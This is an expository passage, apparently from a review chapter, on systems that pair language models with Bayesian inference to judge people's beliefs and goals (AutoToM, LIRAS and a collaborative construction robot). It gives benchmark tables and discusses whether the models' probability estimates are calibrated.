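GPT-4o first picks out what an observer of the story could see, then proposes the fewest variables that might answer the question. For each hidden variable it suggests a few possible values. It also estimates every probability in the resulting Bayesian network, such as how likely a person with a certain belief and goal would be to do what she did. AutoToM drops the least likely values and combines the remaining estimates by Bayes' rule. It then scores the model $M$ on the question $q$, given the observed facts $X$:

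$$U(M,q) = -H\big(P(q \mid X)\big) - \alpha\,|M|$$

$H$ is the entropy of the answer, which is highest when all answers are equally likely. $|M|$ is the number of hidden mental variables, and $\alpha$ is the penalty for each one. If the score is too low, AutoToM tries adding a variable, such as a goal or a belief about another person's belief. If the score is still too low, it includes an earlier step of the story.

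In one example, a florist called Kavya has seen fresh roses in her shop. A monkey then damages them, and she starts to arrange a bouquet. The question is whether she believes the roses are fresh. The first model contains only the state of the roses, what she sees and what she believes. Because the story leaves out whether she noticed the damage, the model gives "fresh" a probability of 0.50. Its score is minus the entropy (0.693) minus a penalty of 0.04, which comes to −0.733, below the threshold of −0.693.

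AutoToM then adds her goal and her action. Suppose GPT-4o estimates that she would start the bouquet with probability 0.9 if she thought the roses were fresh and 0.1 if she thought they were damaged. The probability that she thinks they are fresh is then 0.90. If the penalty for the extra hidden variable is 0.02, the score rises to −0.39 and passes.

This score measures certainty, not accuracy, so the first model would have passed if it had given either answer, even the wrong one, a probability of about 0.64.

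Zhang and colleagues tested AutoToM on five sets of questions, and the table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Questions | AutoToM | AutoToM with variables chosen by people | GPT-4o alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 88.3 | 88.8 | 77.0 |
| BigToM | 86.9 | 86.8 | 82.4 |
| MMToM-QA | 75.5 | 79.8 | 44.0 |
| MuMA-ToM | 81.4 | 84.0 | 63.6 |
| Hi-ToM | 72.5 | 74.0 | 50.0 |
| Average | 80.9 | 82.7 | 63.4 |

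The gain over GPT-4o alone was largest on MMToM-QA, which has very long descriptions, and on Hi-ToM, which asks what one character thinks another thinks. Letting people choose the variables, instead of choosing them automatically, added less than two points on average. A system designed for stories like those in ToMi scored higher on that set, at 98.6%, but it can't answer questions from the other sets.

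Even in these results from February 2025, AutoToM's advantage depended on which model it was compared with. Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro alone scored 86.3% on BigToM, almost the same as AutoToM. The gains over GPT-4o may not carry over to newer models. AutoToM also needs several calls to the language model for each question.

### Letting a language model write the agent

Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) use the language model more narrowly in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*. In their system, LIRAS, the language model writes the model of the agent and its environment, and a planner calculates the probabilities.

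Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small model that also reads images, receives the instructions that human participants saw. It writes the rules of the environment in PDDL, a standard language for planning problems, which states what each action requires and what it changes. Next it lists the agent's possible goals, initial beliefs and action costs, and specifies what the agent can see. It then converts the pictures into the same notation, one grid square at a time. The inference program goes through every combination $h$ of the possible mental states and weighs it by the agent's actions:

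$$P(h \mid a_{1:T}) \propto P(h)\prod_{t=1}^{T} P(a_t \mid b_t, h)$$

where $b_t$ is what the agent would believe at step $t$ under $h$, given what it has seen. The action probabilities come from the softmax rule, with utilities based on the shortest path to each goal.

When the agent is uncertain, the program computes an action's utility in each state the agent considers possible and averages the results. This is fast, but it assigns no value to gathering information. Suppose a key is in one of two boxes and a step to the side would show the agent which. The program computes each utility as if the agent already knew where the key was, so the step has no benefit in either state or in the average. BToM's planner can account for the value of such a step.

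Ying and colleagues compared LIRAS's judgements with people's on the food-truck animations, scenes of an astronaut crossing different kinds of terrain to collect packages, and five versions of the gem game. The table gives correlations with people's average judgements. For the second column of figures, Gemini received the model it had written but made the judgements itself.

| Task | LIRAS | Gemini with the written model | Gemini alone | OpenAI's o3 alone |
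|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food trucks, beliefs | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.52 |
| Food trucks, desires | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| Astronaut, value of packages | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Astronaut, cost of terrain | 0.75 | −0.08 | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| Gems, usual rules | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Gems, two keys per door | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.73 |
| Gems, reusable keys | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
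| Gems, keys open doors of another colour | 0.74 | −0.11 | 0.12 | 0.79 |
| Gems, two players | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.81 |

LIRAS did far better than the small model it uses. Ying and colleagues write in their abstract that it outperformed state-of-the-art models in all domains, but o3, a larger reasoning model, had a higher correlation on three of the nine measures. Those three differences are small and the confidence intervals overlap. The hand-built BToM had reached 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs on a slightly smaller set of food-truck scenarios, so writing the model automatically seems to have reduced accuracy on desires but not on beliefs.

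The gem games test whether a new description is enough to produce a suitable model. In one animation, the player walks up and then turns right towards a distant blue key. Under the usual rules, people thought the player most likely wanted gem B, because a player who wanted another gem would have fetched a closer key on the left. When the instructions said that a key could open any number of doors, people rated gem A about as likely as gem B, since the single key on the right could now open both doors on the way to A. LIRAS's ratings changed in the same way, but the language models alone still rated B highest.

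People still do some of the design. Ying and colleagues wrote a general prompt with a tutorial and an example, and for each task they listed the allowed actions and the size of the grid. The system kept generating models until one ran without errors, but a model that runs can still have the wrong rules. The method works only for environments with discrete states, and its way of reading pictures needs a grid.

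### Predicting a partner's moves

In the construction task of Mangalindan and colleagues, the robot and the person each have a private picture of how the finished structure should look from their side. The robot has to infer the person's picture from four candidates. For each candidate, a small language model, GPT-5.4 nano, predicts what the person would do and compares its predictions with what the person has done. The resulting scores replace the likelihood in Bayes' rule, so the robot doesn't have to solve a planning problem for every candidate. Ordinary code checks that each piece the robot selects is available, fits and has support.

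Five graduate students worked with three versions of the robot. They needed 5.2 steps on average with the full system and 6.4 with a version that didn't infer their picture. Only one student finished with a policy trained by reinforcement learning, and the other four gave up in frustration. Average trust started at 68.6. It rose to 84.9 after the full system and 81.1 after the version without inference, and fell to 57.1 after the learned policy.

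The average probability the robot assigned to the correct picture started at 0.25 and rose at each of two updates. This is encouraging, but five people are too few to establish a difference of about one step. They could also talk to the robot, so some of the rise may have come from what they said.

Each system's performance depended heavily on its partner. In simulations without people, a pair of learned policies finished all ten trials, a pair of language-model planners finished six, and a mixed pair finished none. The learned policies had trained only with each other, and their behavior evidently didn't work well with other partners.

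### When the probabilities are guesses

AutoToM and the robot both use a language model's estimates as likelihoods. Bayes' rule treats these numbers as exact, but a language model's "0.9" may mean only "quite likely". It is therefore reasonable to ask that the estimates be calibrated, so that events given a probability of 0.9 happen about 90% of the time.

Errors in the language model's likelihood estimates matter only if they change the ratios between hypotheses, but those errors can build up over a path. Suppose each step favours the café over the mailbox by 1.2 to 1, but the model's estimates favour the mailbox by the same amount. After ten steps, the café should have a probability of 0.86, but the observer gives it 0.14. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o can misjudge likelihoods when several hypotheses are similar, which is when small errors in the ratios matter most.

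The estimates also have to count each move only once. Read literally, the equations of Mangalindan and colleagues score each candidate on the person's whole history and then multiply that score by the robot's previous belief, which already reflects the earlier moves. If there are two candidates, and the first move favours one by 2 to 1 while the second is uninformative, the probability of the favoured candidate should stay at 0.67. Counting the first move twice raises it to 0.80.

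GPT-4o's answers were right 17.5 percentage points more often when AutoToM combined its estimates by Bayes' rule, which shows that the estimates are useful. The benchmarks don't show whether the estimates are calibrated, because they count only whether the most probable answer is correct, and an observer who is 51% sure scores the same as one who is 99% sure.

The LIRAS comparison gives a reason to leave the calculation to a planner. When both used the same written model, the inference program's judgements had an average correlation of 0.77 with people's, compared with 0.24 for Gemini's. However, Ying and colleagues made this comparison only with the small Gemini model, not with o3, which might have used the written model better. A high correlation with people's ratings also doesn't show that judgements are calibrated, because people can be overconfident and correlation ignores the scale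 of the ratings.

A planner's probabilities aren't automatically calibrated either. They depend on $\beta$, which the LIRAS prompt sets to 1 unless there is a reason for the language model to change it. But a modeller can correct $\beta$ from a modest number of observed choices, whereas a language model's errors may differ from one question to the next. Chen and colleagues took a middle course in their study of shared food by fitting the weights on a language model's scores to people's judgements. Such fitting can correct scores that are consistently too high or too low, but not a wrong ranking of the options.

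Mangalindan and colleagues leave calibrated estimates to future work. Because the experimenters know which picture each person has, they could test calibration directly by checking whether the pictures the robot gives a probability of 0.7 are correct about 70% of the time. That would take many more trials, since five people with two updates each provide only ten sets of probabilities.
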